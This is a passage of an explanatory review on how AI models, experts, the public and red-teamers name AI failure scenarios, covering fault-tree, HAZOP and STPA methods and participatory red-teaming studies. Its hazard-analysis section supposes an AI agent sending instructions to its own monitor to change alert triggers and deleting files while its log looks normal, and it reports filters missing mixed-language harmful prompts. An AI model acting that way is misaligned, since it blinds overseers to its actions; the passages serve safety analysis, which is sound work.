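Kauk compared different models, but organisations that simulate a panel of experts often use a single model with several personas, which may not differ as much as people do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They wanted to estimate how much AI would help criminals in nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part, and each had to provide 50 estimates for a single ransomware scenario. This process takes weeks or months, so the researchers also wrote five expert personas for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and used them to produce estimates at scale.

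Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario. On the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human experts on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were less close, at up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts sometimes expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

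The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human ones. Murray and colleagues note that this could reflect real agreement, or that the personas may not have been diverse enough. The second seems likely, since all five shared the same training and differed only in a paragraph of instructions. Their agreement also doesn't show that their reasoning was sound, since they sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help criminals less than a weaker one, even though the prompt said the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could.

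Murray and colleagues chose the nine attacks themselves, with advice from human experts, and favoured attacks that had been common in the past. As with Kauk's question, the panel didn't invent any scenarios. Personas that give similar numbers might still suggest different attacks if asked. A fair test would ask the nine experts and the five personas to list attacks before anyone had chosen any, then count how many distinct ones each group produced. The researchers would also have to compare equal numbers of lists, because nine people would probably name more attacks than five personas even if they were no more imaginative.

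### Why the answers might be so alike

An obvious explanation for the models' similar answers is that developers train them on much of the same public writing. Stories about machines that turn on their makers are common in that writing, both in fiction and in AI safety research, so models may repeat them simply because they have seen them often. The similar answers from American and Chinese models are only weak evidence against this explanation, because their developers may also use much of the same text.

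A researcher could test whether training text affects which failures a model names by training copies of a freely available model on different material and asking each copy for scenarios. If a copy trained on crime reports named malicious use far more often, the text would be a likely cause. Part of the method already exists. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* describes models that researchers trained further on harms reported in the news. The aim was to produce better and more varied lists of impacts, but the same technique could show how much the training text changes the failures a model names.

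Tuning is another possible cause. After a model has learned from text, its developer usually trains it further to give answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer familiar and sensible answers, this training will favour typical scenarios over odd ones, even when the original text contained plenty of both. Kauk considers this training a plausible reason for the models' narrow spread. It could also help explain why the newer half of his models agreed more closely on the probability than the older half, though the newer models may simply share more training text.

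When a developer releases a model's untuned and tuned versions, researchers can test whether tuning narrows the range of failures in its scenarios. They could ask each version for a thousand scenarios and count the distinct failure modes. If the untuned version produced many more, tuning would be the likely cause. Reviewers would have to remove the nonsense before counting, because untuned models follow instructions poorly and random text can look like variety.

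The models may also be repeating published polls. Several surveys have asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and the results are widely available online. Kauk searched the models' explanations for words such as "survey", "experts" and "forecasters" and found at least one in 18% of the explanations. This is weak evidence either way, since a model can use a poll without mentioning it and can mention experts without relying on them. Polls explain the models' agreement on 10% better than their agreement on loss of control, because a poll that asks only for a probability contains no information about the cause.

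Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from training. That test would be convincing but expensive, and only someone who trains large models could run it. It would be cheaper to ask models about a risk that nobody has polled. If they still gave nearly the same number, they must be getting it from a source other than polls.

Developers train models to refuse some requests about weapons, but this training is a less likely explanation for the absence of malicious use, because 97% of Kauk's queries produced a valid answer and most of the rest were technical failures. A model could still leave out a topic without refusing to answer. A researcher could test for this by asking for an ordinary list of AI risks and checking whether bioterrorism appears.

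Finally, the models may agree because the question has an answer that most informed people would also give. Researchers could test this without training a model. They could put Kauk's four options to AI specialists and members of the public, vary the definitions, and ask separately about disasters that fall short of extinction. They could also ask everyone, including the models, to write scenarios before seeing any options.

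## Does expertise narrow imagination?

Training may be why language models give such similar answers, and professional training could have a similar effect on people. The case for experts, though, is that their knowledge lets them name failures that others can't. A person who has never heard of a battery terminal won't suggest that a corroded one stopped the car. But years of practice also teach experts where faults usually lie, so they may look there first and stop once they find a good explanation. Psychologists call a version of this functional fixedness, the tendency to stick to approaches that have worked before.

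Both effects can occur in the same person, so we need to know which is larger when someone has to list what could go wrong. The closest experiments concern cars, university courses and safety gear rather than AI, and several are more than 40 years old. They mostly suggest that experts' lists are about as incomplete as everyone else's. The evidence that expertise makes people less imaginative comes from a different kind of task, so it is harder to apply to threat scenarios.

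### The car that wouldn't start

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing causes. They used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes, for a car that won't start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems.

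Some students saw the whole tree, and others saw one that lacked three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see. The instructions said that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who saw the whole tree put 39 of every 100 failures under the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 8 under "other". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "other", but they put 14 there. They assigned most of the difference to the branches they were shown, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43.

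The team then repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures for both groups.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had allowed for the gap | "Other" on the cut tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
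| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, but the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. They moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for students who saw the same cut tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found a similar pattern in a later experiment. People who knew more about the subject still failed to adjust fully for missing branches, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less. Expertise seems to help people notice a gap, but not nearly enough to correct for it.

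Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error: people might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or judge the tree by how credible its source seems. Failure to think of causes consistently contributed to the error, and confusion about the branches sometimes made it worse.

An incomplete tree can also make the whole system look safer. In a second study by Fischhoff and his co-authors, people who saw an incomplete tree judged the car less likely to fail at all than people who saw the full one. If an AI company gave its specialists a risk form with no box for emotional dependency, and they behaved like the people in these experiments, they might leave dependency out and also judge the product safer than they would have with a complete form.

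However, the students and mechanics in the 1978 experiments divided 100 failures among causes that someone else had listed, which is closer to rating scenarios than to thinking of them.

### Short lists that feel complete

Charles Gettys and his team at the University of Oklahoma had people write the lists themselves. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) summarises three years of this work, funded by the US Navy's research office. In one experiment, Tom Mehle gave written descriptions of faulty cars to mechanics from the university's motor pool and to undergraduates who said they knew something about cars. Both groups thought aloud while they listed possible causes.

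The undergraduates named an average of 3.43 causes per problem and the mechanics 3.36. Mehle pooled everyone's lists, removed the illogical entries, and was left with about 18 possible causes per problem. He then used a mathematical model to estimate how many causes nobody had named, which raised the total to 21.5. The average person had named less than a fifth of either total. A pooled list of AI failures would also need to be corrected for the failures nobody named.

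The participants also thought their lists were far more complete than they were. Each person estimated the probability that the real cause was on their list. If the estimates had all been right, the probabilities of the pooled causes would have added up to about 5, but the probabilities of separate causes can't add up to more than 1.

Mechanics in Mehle's study didn't list more causes than amateurs, but that doesn't show that training had narrowed their imagination. Mehle couldn't tell whether the mechanics' three causes were more likely than the undergraduates' three, and a customer with a broken car wants a short list of likely causes. Earlier work by Gettys and a colleague suggested that people habitually add a new explanation only when it can compete with the best ones they already have. That habit suits a mechanic, who is looking for one cause, but someone writing threat scenarios needs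 to consider unlikely causes as well.

In another experiment, participants saw some of the courses a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. The researchers used 166,858 enrolment records to calculate how likely each list was to contain the true major. The probability was 48% for ordinary students' lists and 51% for professional curriculum advisers' lists. Anyone who listed every major with at least a 2% chance would have reached 89%. The advisers' lead was statistically reliable but tiny compared with what both groups missed.

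Another experiment shows how one explanation can make others harder to think of. Participants had to identify "area X", where most people spend only a short time, the smells are unusual and the gates open only in business hours. Those first told that a bakery would fit the clues tended to suggest restaurants, fruit stands and flower shops, while those told that a dump would fit tended to suggest chemical plants and public toilets. When the researchers asked people to find a place that fitted the clues for a different reason, those who succeeded showed almost no bias towards places like the example.

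These participants weren't experts, so the experiment can't show that experts are more prone to the error. But experts often start with an explanation in mind. A security specialist who hears that a chatbot gave out a stranger's phone number may think of a data thief, then list more kinds of theft. Being asked for another reason might lead the same specialist to think of a bored user who only wanted somewhere to go that evening.

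Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 psychology graduate students how their own department could keep attracting talented graduate students. The students averaged 26 distinct ideas each, and nine of the 12 had at least one idea in every broad category. People in earlier experiments had averaged 12 ideas, but on a different problem, so the difference may not show that expertise widens imagination.

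The graduate students then did just as well against undergraduates on a problem where their expertise should have helped little. They also scored about twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of household objects, such as a coat hanger. Engelmann and Gettys concluded that a general talent for producing varied ideas probably explained the results, and that the effect of expertise remained unsettled. In the earlier Oklahoma work, scores on the same test correlated at 0.51 with people's ability to generate hypotheses, while general intelligence and academic achievement were only weakly related to that ability. A company that wants longer lists might do better to choose inventive specialists than to replace its specialists with amateurs.

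### Outsiders who win contests

Innovation research offers the best evidence that familiarity gets in the way of new ideas. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 scientific problems that 26 firms had failed to solve in-house. The firms posted the problems through InnoCentive, a company that runs prize contests, and more than 12,000 scientists expressed interest. Solvers were more likely to win when they rated the problem as further from their own field. Women also did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani interpret as an advantage of being outside the scientific establishment.

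They also describe a chemical engineering problem that had long held up a firm. It had seemed to be a chemistry problem, but an outside physicist eventually solved it with principles from electromagnetism.

This is impressive, but the contests favoured outsiders because the firms posted only problems their own specialists had failed to solve. The firms had presumably already solved most problems that familiar methods could handle. The winners were also scientists, so their success is little evidence of what the general public could do.

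Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, avoided this difficulty by testing each person as both an insider and an outsider. They recruited 213 roofers, carpenters and inline skaters, who all need safety gear comfortable enough to wear, and asked each person to suggest improvements to all three groups' gear. People's ideas for other groups' gear were more novel than their ideas for their own, but less ready for use. The gain in novelty grew with the distance between the fields and was largest among the most original ideas.

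Franke and colleagues offer two reasons for the gain, and only the first concerns a narrowed imagination. People from outside a field are less attached to its usual solutions, and they can also bring solutions that are ordinary in their own field. When the manufacturer 3M was looking for ways to prevent infections in surgery, for example, a specialist in theatrical make-up, who already knew how to stick things to skin without infecting it, made a substantial contribution. The surgeons may have missed such solutions because they didn't know make-up techniques, not because their imagination had narrowed.

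*The Value of Crowdsourcing* (2012), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Poetz and Schreier, compared ideas for baby products from a company's professionals with ideas from its customers. The company's executives, who didn't know who had written each idea, rated the customers' ideas as more novel and more beneficial to customers, but somewhat less feasible.

Unlike threat writing, all three studies began with a problem that someone had already found. Jeppesen and Lakhani stress that contests need a clear test of success. In 1714, for example, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude at sea and specified how accurate it had to be. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that the answer lay in astronomy, but the clockmaker John Harrison found a practical solution with a better clock. His success is a good argument for letting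 outsiders enter, but everyone already knew that sailors were getting lost and could check whether the clock worked. Someone looking for an unknown failure in an AI system also has to find the problem, and often can't prove it is real until it harms somebody.

A contest also needs only one excellent answer, so a thousand useless entries do little damage. But a list of threat scenarios has to cover many failures, and reviewers must spend time on every bad suggestion. Outsiders' occasional brilliant ideas are less useful if nobody can identify them.

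Unlike a failure, a product idea also has to appeal to a buyer. The person a failure hurts may not be a customer. Executives looking for originality would probably pass over a recipe chatbot that confuses grams with ounces, though the mistake could still make someone ill.

The findings on related fields probably carry over to threat writing, at least in part. The firm behind the recipe chatbot could ask for scenarios from a hospital pharmacist, who may have watched colleagues click through so many safety alerts that they stopped reading them. The pharmacist might worry about cooks ignoring repeated allergy warnings well before the chatbot's engineers did. Judging by the findings on roofers and skaters, some of the pharmacist's other suggestions wouldn't suit a chatbot, so the engineers would have to sort them.

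### Who writes scenarios in computing research

Scenario planners have argued for years about who should take part. Their method, which began in military and policy planning in the 1950s, usually involves writing several plausible futures instead of predicting one. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) summarises the case for mixed groups: expert forecasts of technology are prone to bias, every set of scenarios reflects somebody's choices, and people with different life experiences can make the scenarios more realistic. Some advocates also want "other experts" from neighbouring fields, who would serve much the same purpose as the roofers and skaters.

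This is mostly an argument about realism and fairness. Barnett and colleagues counted who took part in scenario projects but didn't measure whether mixed groups found failures that experts had missed. They reviewed 59 papers from January 2015 to January 2025 on emerging technologies, all in the digital library of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. In three papers, the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios alone. The table shows who wrote the scenarios in the other 56.

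| What participants could do | Experts only | Experts and non-experts | Non-experts only | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate or comment on scenarios | 19 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Change scenarios that researchers had started | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Help create scenarios | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Control the process | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 15 | 12 | 2 |

Experts alone wrote the scenarios in nearly half of these papers. The review defines experts as people with a professional background in the technology or its field. The most common arrangement by far was for experts to write and participants to react. Such a project may be described as participatory without showing which failures the participants would have named. Like the students with the cut fault tree, the participants could judge only what someone had shown them.

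Only 10 of the 59 papers in the review mainly aimed to anticipate threats and risks, while 22 mainly collected people's needs and values. The review also leaves out journals on futures studies, where much of the older research on scenario planning appears.

### Guide words and control actions

Safety engineers have known for decades that people name the obvious causes and stop, so they invented methods that make people keep looking. If these methods work, the short lists in the Oklahoma experiments show only what experts list when nobody prompts them.

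The chemical industry developed HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability study", in the 1960s. A team goes through a design one part at a time and writes down what each part should do. It then combines that intention with each of a fixed list of guide words, typically "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". If cooling water should flow through a pipe, the team considers a blockage for "no flow" and water running backwards for "reverse flow". An engineer who thinks reverse flow is impossible has to explain why.

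The same words work on an AI system. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to repair its software, and a monitoring program sends alerts to an engineer who can pause the agent. "No alerts" might mean that the monitor has crashed and the engineer takes the silence for good news. "More alerts" might mean that the engineer starts to ignore them. "Reverse" might make somebody ask whether the agent can send instructions to the monitor and change what sets off an alert, even though the word sounds silly when alerts travel from the monitor to the engineer.

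In STPA, the method that Tetteh and colleagues automated, analysts diagram who controls what, then ask four questions about every control action, or command. The method grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that accidents in complex systems often happen when every component works as designed but the components interact badly.

| Question | A possible failure |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The agent keeps deleting files because its activity log looks normal |
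| What if someone gives it when they shouldn't? | The agent stops halfway through moving a database, which splits customers' records between two systems |
| What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The agent has already sent a faulty update to customers |
| What if it ends too soon or lasts too long? | The pause expires before the engineer finds the cause, or continues until an urgent security repair is overdue |

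Most people would probably think of the failure in the top row without help. The database failure is harder to foresee, because engineers tend to think of a pause button as purely protective. Each answer then becomes a safety rule, such as letting the agent stop only when the records are intact.

Researchers cannot easily measure how many hazards the methods still miss, because they would need a complete list for comparison. The Oklahoma team's course problem avoids this difficulty because enrolment records supplied the right answers. Gettys and colleagues built a computer aid from the majors that other people had associated with each individual course. After participants finished their own lists, the aid showed them majors that fitted several of the student's courses, and they could add any they liked. The advisers' chance of having listed the true major rose from 51% to 60%, and the students'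 from 48% to 57%. The aid closed only about a quarter of the gap between the participants' lists and the best possible one.

HAZOP and STPA might do better, because analysts using them ask a question about every part of a system and don't depend on other people's suggestions. But when Tetteh and colleagues gave two pairs of language models the same form to fill in, the weaker pair missed far more than the stronger pair, so the results may still depend heavily on who does the analysis. To test this with people, researchers could have two teams of engineers analyse the same AI system separately, then estimate what both teams missed, much as Mehle did with the cars.

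HAZOP teams also think together in a meeting, which may lead them to miss ideas. In the Oklahoma experiments, the lists of people working alone had a 34% chance of including the student's true major. Discussion in groups of four raised this to 43%, but merging four individual lists without discussion raised it to 54%. A HAZOP leader could get some of this benefit by asking everyone to write answers to a guide word before anyone speaks.

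A more serious limit is that a team can apply a guide word only to something on its diagram. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which experts had overlooked a route to disaster, and several involve connections or effects that a diagram could easily leave out. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, five emergency cooling systems were supposed to be independent, but their electrical cables ran close together and a single fire damaged all five. Unless its diagram showed the cables, a team could have asked "what if there is no cooling?" about each system and still missed the fire.

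In another of their cases, dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly losses rose. Experts were also slow to notice acid rain from coal-fired power stations, though they had long known about accidents in coal mines. The researchers chose these examples with hindsight, so the examples don't show how often experts make such mistakes. But they resemble the failures that AI specialists have been slow to list. For example, a person may come to depend on a chatbot over several months and stop calling their friends without ever receiving a wrong answer, and a diagram of the system is unlikely to include those friends.

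## Do different people name different failures or rank the same ones differently?

A company that wants more people's views on what could go wrong with its AI system can let them vote on a list written by its specialists, or invite them before anyone writes the list. A vote is much cheaper, and it is enough if everyone has roughly the same failures in mind and disagrees only about which are most serious. If different people would name different failures, the company needs to involve them before the list is written. Otherwise they are in the same position as the students who saw the fault tree with branches removed and mostly spread the blame over the branches that remained.

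Most research that compares groups gives them a finished list of failures, so it is good evidence of how they rank failures but poor evidence of which ones they would name themselves. A few studies that let people look for failures themselves suggest that people in different places name different ones, at least when a failure depends on local customs, language or prejudice. These studies don't settle whether the same is true of large-scale risks such as loss of control.

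### Four studies that asked people to rate a list

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of whom also lived in Germany. The researchers compiled 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, and each participant rated a random 15 for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The table shows how likely each group considered some of the statements, on a scale from −100 to +100.

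| Within ten years, AI... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 |
| knows my secrets | 53 | 18 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 |

Compared with the German public, the experts on average expected AI to do more, with less risk and more benefit. They thought loneliness and loss of control much less likely, and favouritism towards some groups much more likely. If a company replaced its experts' votes with the public's, loneliness would probably move up its list and favouritism would move down.

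Despite these gaps, the two groups' average ratings across the 71 statements correlated at 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for whether a development would be good or bad. Some of that agreement is trivial, because the list mixes benefits with threats and nearly everyone prefers an AI that improves health to one that criminals misuse. The gaps on single statements are also uncertain, because each of the 119 experts rated 15 statements, which gives only about 25 expert ratings per statement.

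In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 risks, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than experts did, but the two groups ranked them in much the same way. For example, both considered existential risks less likely but more damaging than economic or ethical ones. The clearest exception was misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, which voters rated as worse, relative to the other risks, than experts did. The researchers recruited the experts by emailing 8,000 people who had published machine-learning papers, so the 120 who answered may not be typical.

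Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the two groups differed much more on some worries than on others. Among US adults, 56% were extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts. For the loss of human connection, the figures were 57% and 37%. But 55% of each group was highly concerned about bias, and the two groups were also close on inaccurate information. Female experts were far more worried than male experts about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information, while most differences between men and women in the general public were minimal. Adding more women to an expert panel might therefore change its ranking more than adding women to a public survey would.

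The last of the four studies compared experts only with one another. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own in later rounds. The panel rated the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. It estimated that, without extra precautions, 18 of them each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

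Even within one group of experts, the ranking depended on the question and on who answered it. The experts rated severity only in areas they knew, but everyone chose three top concerns from the whole list. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8% of answers. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth among top concerns.

### What the lists left out

These ratings could not reveal a failure that was missing from the list. Brauner and colleagues drew their 71 statements from expert workshops and earlier research, and none is about AI giving false information, so the ratings don't show whether the German respondents worried about it. But hallucination was one of the two failures that Li and colleagues' American respondents named most often when they were given no list.

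Saeri and colleagues took their list of risks from the repository, so it had the same gaps, and their panel couldn't rate gradual disempowerment as a single risk. AI welfare was on the list, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale was harm to an AI system. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left the AI welfare results out of their charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings to mean the risk is unimportant.

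Research on stereotypes also often relies on ready-made statements. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023), a project that surveyed people in India, notes that annotators can usually only judge whether a given statement is valid, not add what they know. This may lead researchers to underestimate harm in other parts of the world.

### What students in Ghana, Nigeria and India found

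For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. More than 500 students tried to get image generators to produce harmful pictures, preferably from innocent-looking prompts. They submitted 26,139 pictures and labelled the harm in each. They could pick a familiar label, such as stereotypes, violence or sexual content, or choose "other" and explain a harm that didn't fit the list.

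Their explanations include failures that a safety team in California would be unlikely to list. Students in Ghana objected to a picture of Ga people fishing on a Tuesday, which is taboo, and to one of a man waving with his left hand. A student in Mangalore reported a picture of a monitor lizard inside a house, which is a bad omen. Another asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and got a picture of a handshake, when the child should have touched the elder's feet. A request for a surgeon from the Ewe, a Ghanaian ethnic group, produced a picture of a white man operating on a sheep.

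The sheep and the handshake are clearly errors. The lizard is harder to judge, because the student asked for a lizard in a house and got one. Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a developer should do about such pictures. A developer might reasonably decide to do nothing, but it can't decide that until someone tells it about the omen.

Whether these are new failure modes again depends on how broad the categories are. The surgeon fits under erasure, a harm researchers had already described many times. An earlier online contest, Adversarial Nibbler, had also turned up pictures of people eating food their religion forbids. Omens and taboos are much harder to fit under any label on the form. The individual prompts were almost all new, with only 83 of the students' roughly 20,500 also appearing in the contest.

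The contest used the same form as the students, and an estimated 57% of its entrants came from North America, but comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of where people live. The students attended workshops, and the researchers kept urging them to draw on their own surroundings. The contest was unsupervised, and one person supplied a large part of its material. Contest prompts mentioned something specific to a culture more often (74%, compared with 58% for the students), but the students' references covered a wider range of subjects, including food, rituals and social life. Both their background and the researchers' urging probably helped the students find local failures.

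Language also mattered. Many students mixed English with a local language, and Rastogi and colleagues checked whether this made two safety filters, programs that flag harmful prompts, miss them. In one case, a filter passed a request for a man serving raw pork in a "masjid" but flagged the same request with the word "mosque". Perspective API, one of the two filters, missed about a quarter of the mixed-language prompts that it flagged in English.

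But the same filter also flagged many mixed prompts that it passed in English (5.0% of the total, compared with 5.3% that slipped through). Mixing languages seems to make the filter inconsistent more than it makes it lenient. The other filter showed a similar but smaller pattern.

The students were younger and more educated than most people in their regions, and their training materials were in English. The Nigerian students hardly used the "other" box, so the analysis of unlisted harms covers only Ghana and India. But some of them did raise such a harm at a workshop in Kano, where they objected to a picture of a cat's eye because people there associate cats with witchcraft.

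People in the same country can also notice different things. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023) describes focus groups on image generators in South Asia. Only participants from an oppressed caste in India described in depth how the pictures demeaned Dalits, the people whom the caste system places lowest. People from Pakistan and Bangladesh stressed how Indian the pictures of South Asia looked, a point that Indian participants made less forcefully. A company could therefore recruit several Indian testers and still not learn about failures related to caste.

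### Asking people to provoke insults against themselves

The Dalit example suggests inviting the people a stereotype targets to red-team models. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried this in South Korea for *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruiting 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory word, and often assume that people who went to them are less able. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice.

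The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Many of the prompts came from their own lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain district wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and asked ChatGPT to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and then gossips about the interview to a friend. The parent ChatGPT played remarked that the candidate looked shabby and lacked confidence, neither of which was in the prompt.

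Participants also objected to answers that an outsider might have accepted. They complained most often (35 times) that a chatbot took for granted that regional universities are inferior. In 27 cases, a chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Some answers advised the user to overcome the discrimination through personal effort, and participants consistently considered this advice harmful.

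The participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the session. They also became less confident that other people valued their group, although their self-esteem as individuals didn't measurably change. One participant said of a chatbot's answers that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

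Even so, 14 participants said that 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. Kim and colleagues had turned away seven applicants whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggested a risk of trauma, so an organiser who screens less carefully might do more harm. Nobody checked whether the effects lasted. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from reading abuse of any kind. In Phagwara, where Rastogi and colleagues paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

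Dalal (2024) argues in *Provocation* that organisers aren't explicit enough about what members of marginalised groups stand to gain or suffer by taking part. That seems fair, since an organiser who recruits people because a failure hurts them should be able to tell them what will happen to their findings.

The Korean study provides limited evidence about which failures people would name, because the researchers chose the stereotype in advance. Participants contributed scenarios and judged the answers, but they couldn't switch to a failure they thought mattered more. They believed that outsiders couldn't have asked such good questions, but the study included no outsiders to test this.

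### Does identity show what someone knows?

A sceptic could say that recruiting by nationality, sex or caste selects for the wrong thing, because people foresee failures by knowing how others use a system. Recruiters couldn't tell from a woman's ethnic group, for example, whether she has ever asked a chatbot about her prescriptions.

An exercise by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind provides some support for this objection. Testers who belonged to the targeted group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But all the testers lived in the US, where most people know the common stereotypes about race and gender. Outsiders might do much worse with a more local prejudice, such as the one against *jibangdae*.

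Identity made more difference when people judged the results, mainly when the rule concerned hate speech. Raters from the targeted group found hate speech in 50% of those conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. Raters from the targeted group were more likely to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. A team with only one kind of rater would probably have missed some of these problems.

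The wording of the question can hide such differences. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful they thought others would find them. Ethnic groups differed in their own reactions, but the gaps between demographic groups narrowed when people judged for others. An organiser who asks participants to speak for the average user may therefore lose some of the differences in perspective they were invited to provide.

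People's jobs can affect which failures they notice as much as their identities do. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which medical professionals found critical clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked, and the writers in Kieslich and colleagues' study emphasised different harms depending on their jobs. But selecting people by job title would not have identified those who described the Dalit stereotypes.

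The objection therefore holds for only some failures. An organiser looking for dangerous medical advice should recruit people who give or follow such advice, whatever their background. For insults and exclusion, membership of the group being insulted or excluded is a reasonable but rough guide to whom to recruit. *AI's Regimes of Representation* warns against assuming that people automatically have their community's knowledge.

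A better test would recruit members and non-members of a group, some with experience of the system and some without. Everyone would list failures before seeing any categories. None of these studies did this, so they can't separate the effect of group membership from the effect of experience with the system.

### Who is missing from each pool

The usual pools of people are narrow, and even a rough guide is useful when whole groups are absent. The table gives figures for some of the participants in these studies.

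| Source | Group | Makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Delphi panel, 2026 | 68% men; 79% from Europe or North America |
| Experts | Academics in the German survey, 2024 | 78% men; 73% from Germany or the Netherlands |
| Experts | Machine-learning authors in the US voter study, 2024 | 99 of about 120 were men |
| Public | Entrants to the Adversarial Nibbler contest | 57% from North America; 7% from Latin America |
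| Contractors | Google DeepMind's testers and raters, 2024 | All lived in the US; 1% were 65 or older; 1% were Muslim |

Pew Research Center also had too few Black or Hispanic experts to report their views separately, which it says reflects the makeup of the field. Google DeepMind's testers and raters included few Muslims or Hindus (about 1% each), which may also matter because many of the failures that the students in Ghana and India reported concerned religious rules.

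Public exercises tend to leave out children and people who avoid AI. The German survey included nobody under 18, the four universities recruited only adults, and nearly all of Li and colleagues' respondents had already used generative AI. Children also use these systems, and there are recorded incidents involving them. A parent or teacher can report some of what goes wrong, but probably not what a teenager tells a chatbot in private.

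Recruiting people from a group isn't always enough to find the failures that affect them. Google DeepMind's testers and raters included many people with disabilities, and 12.5% of them reported one that affected their vision. But when testers were given a group to target, it was defined only by race and gender, so testers with poor sight had no instruction to show how chatbots fail people like them. Weidinger and colleagues had a sensible reason for keeping the groups simple, since more complicated instructions would have been hard to follow, but this limited what the testers were likely to find.

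A language model has no age or nationality, so its equivalent gaps come from its training text and the languages people prompt it in. Kauk's prompt was only in English. A model can also leave out failures that people have named. Rastogi and colleagues used a model to sort the students' comments into themes, and warn that it may have missed some non-Western themes entirely. The two researchers who reviewed its groupings could confirm that the themes it found were real, but had no way to check for themes it missed.

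## Does combining sources produce new scenarios?

Every source leaves some failures out, so an organisation might ask several sources and merge their lists. How much it gains depends on how different the lists are. Ten lists that all cover biased answers and made-up facts are little more useful than one, but a short list of unusual failures from an overlooked source may add a lot.

Researchers have rarely merged lists of AI failures from different kinds of author and counted what each list added. Much more research compares people's ideas for new products and businesses with those of language models. These studies show how quickly a source's ideas start to repeat and what stops the repetition, but they can't show whether a warning is right.

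### Good ideas and varied ideas

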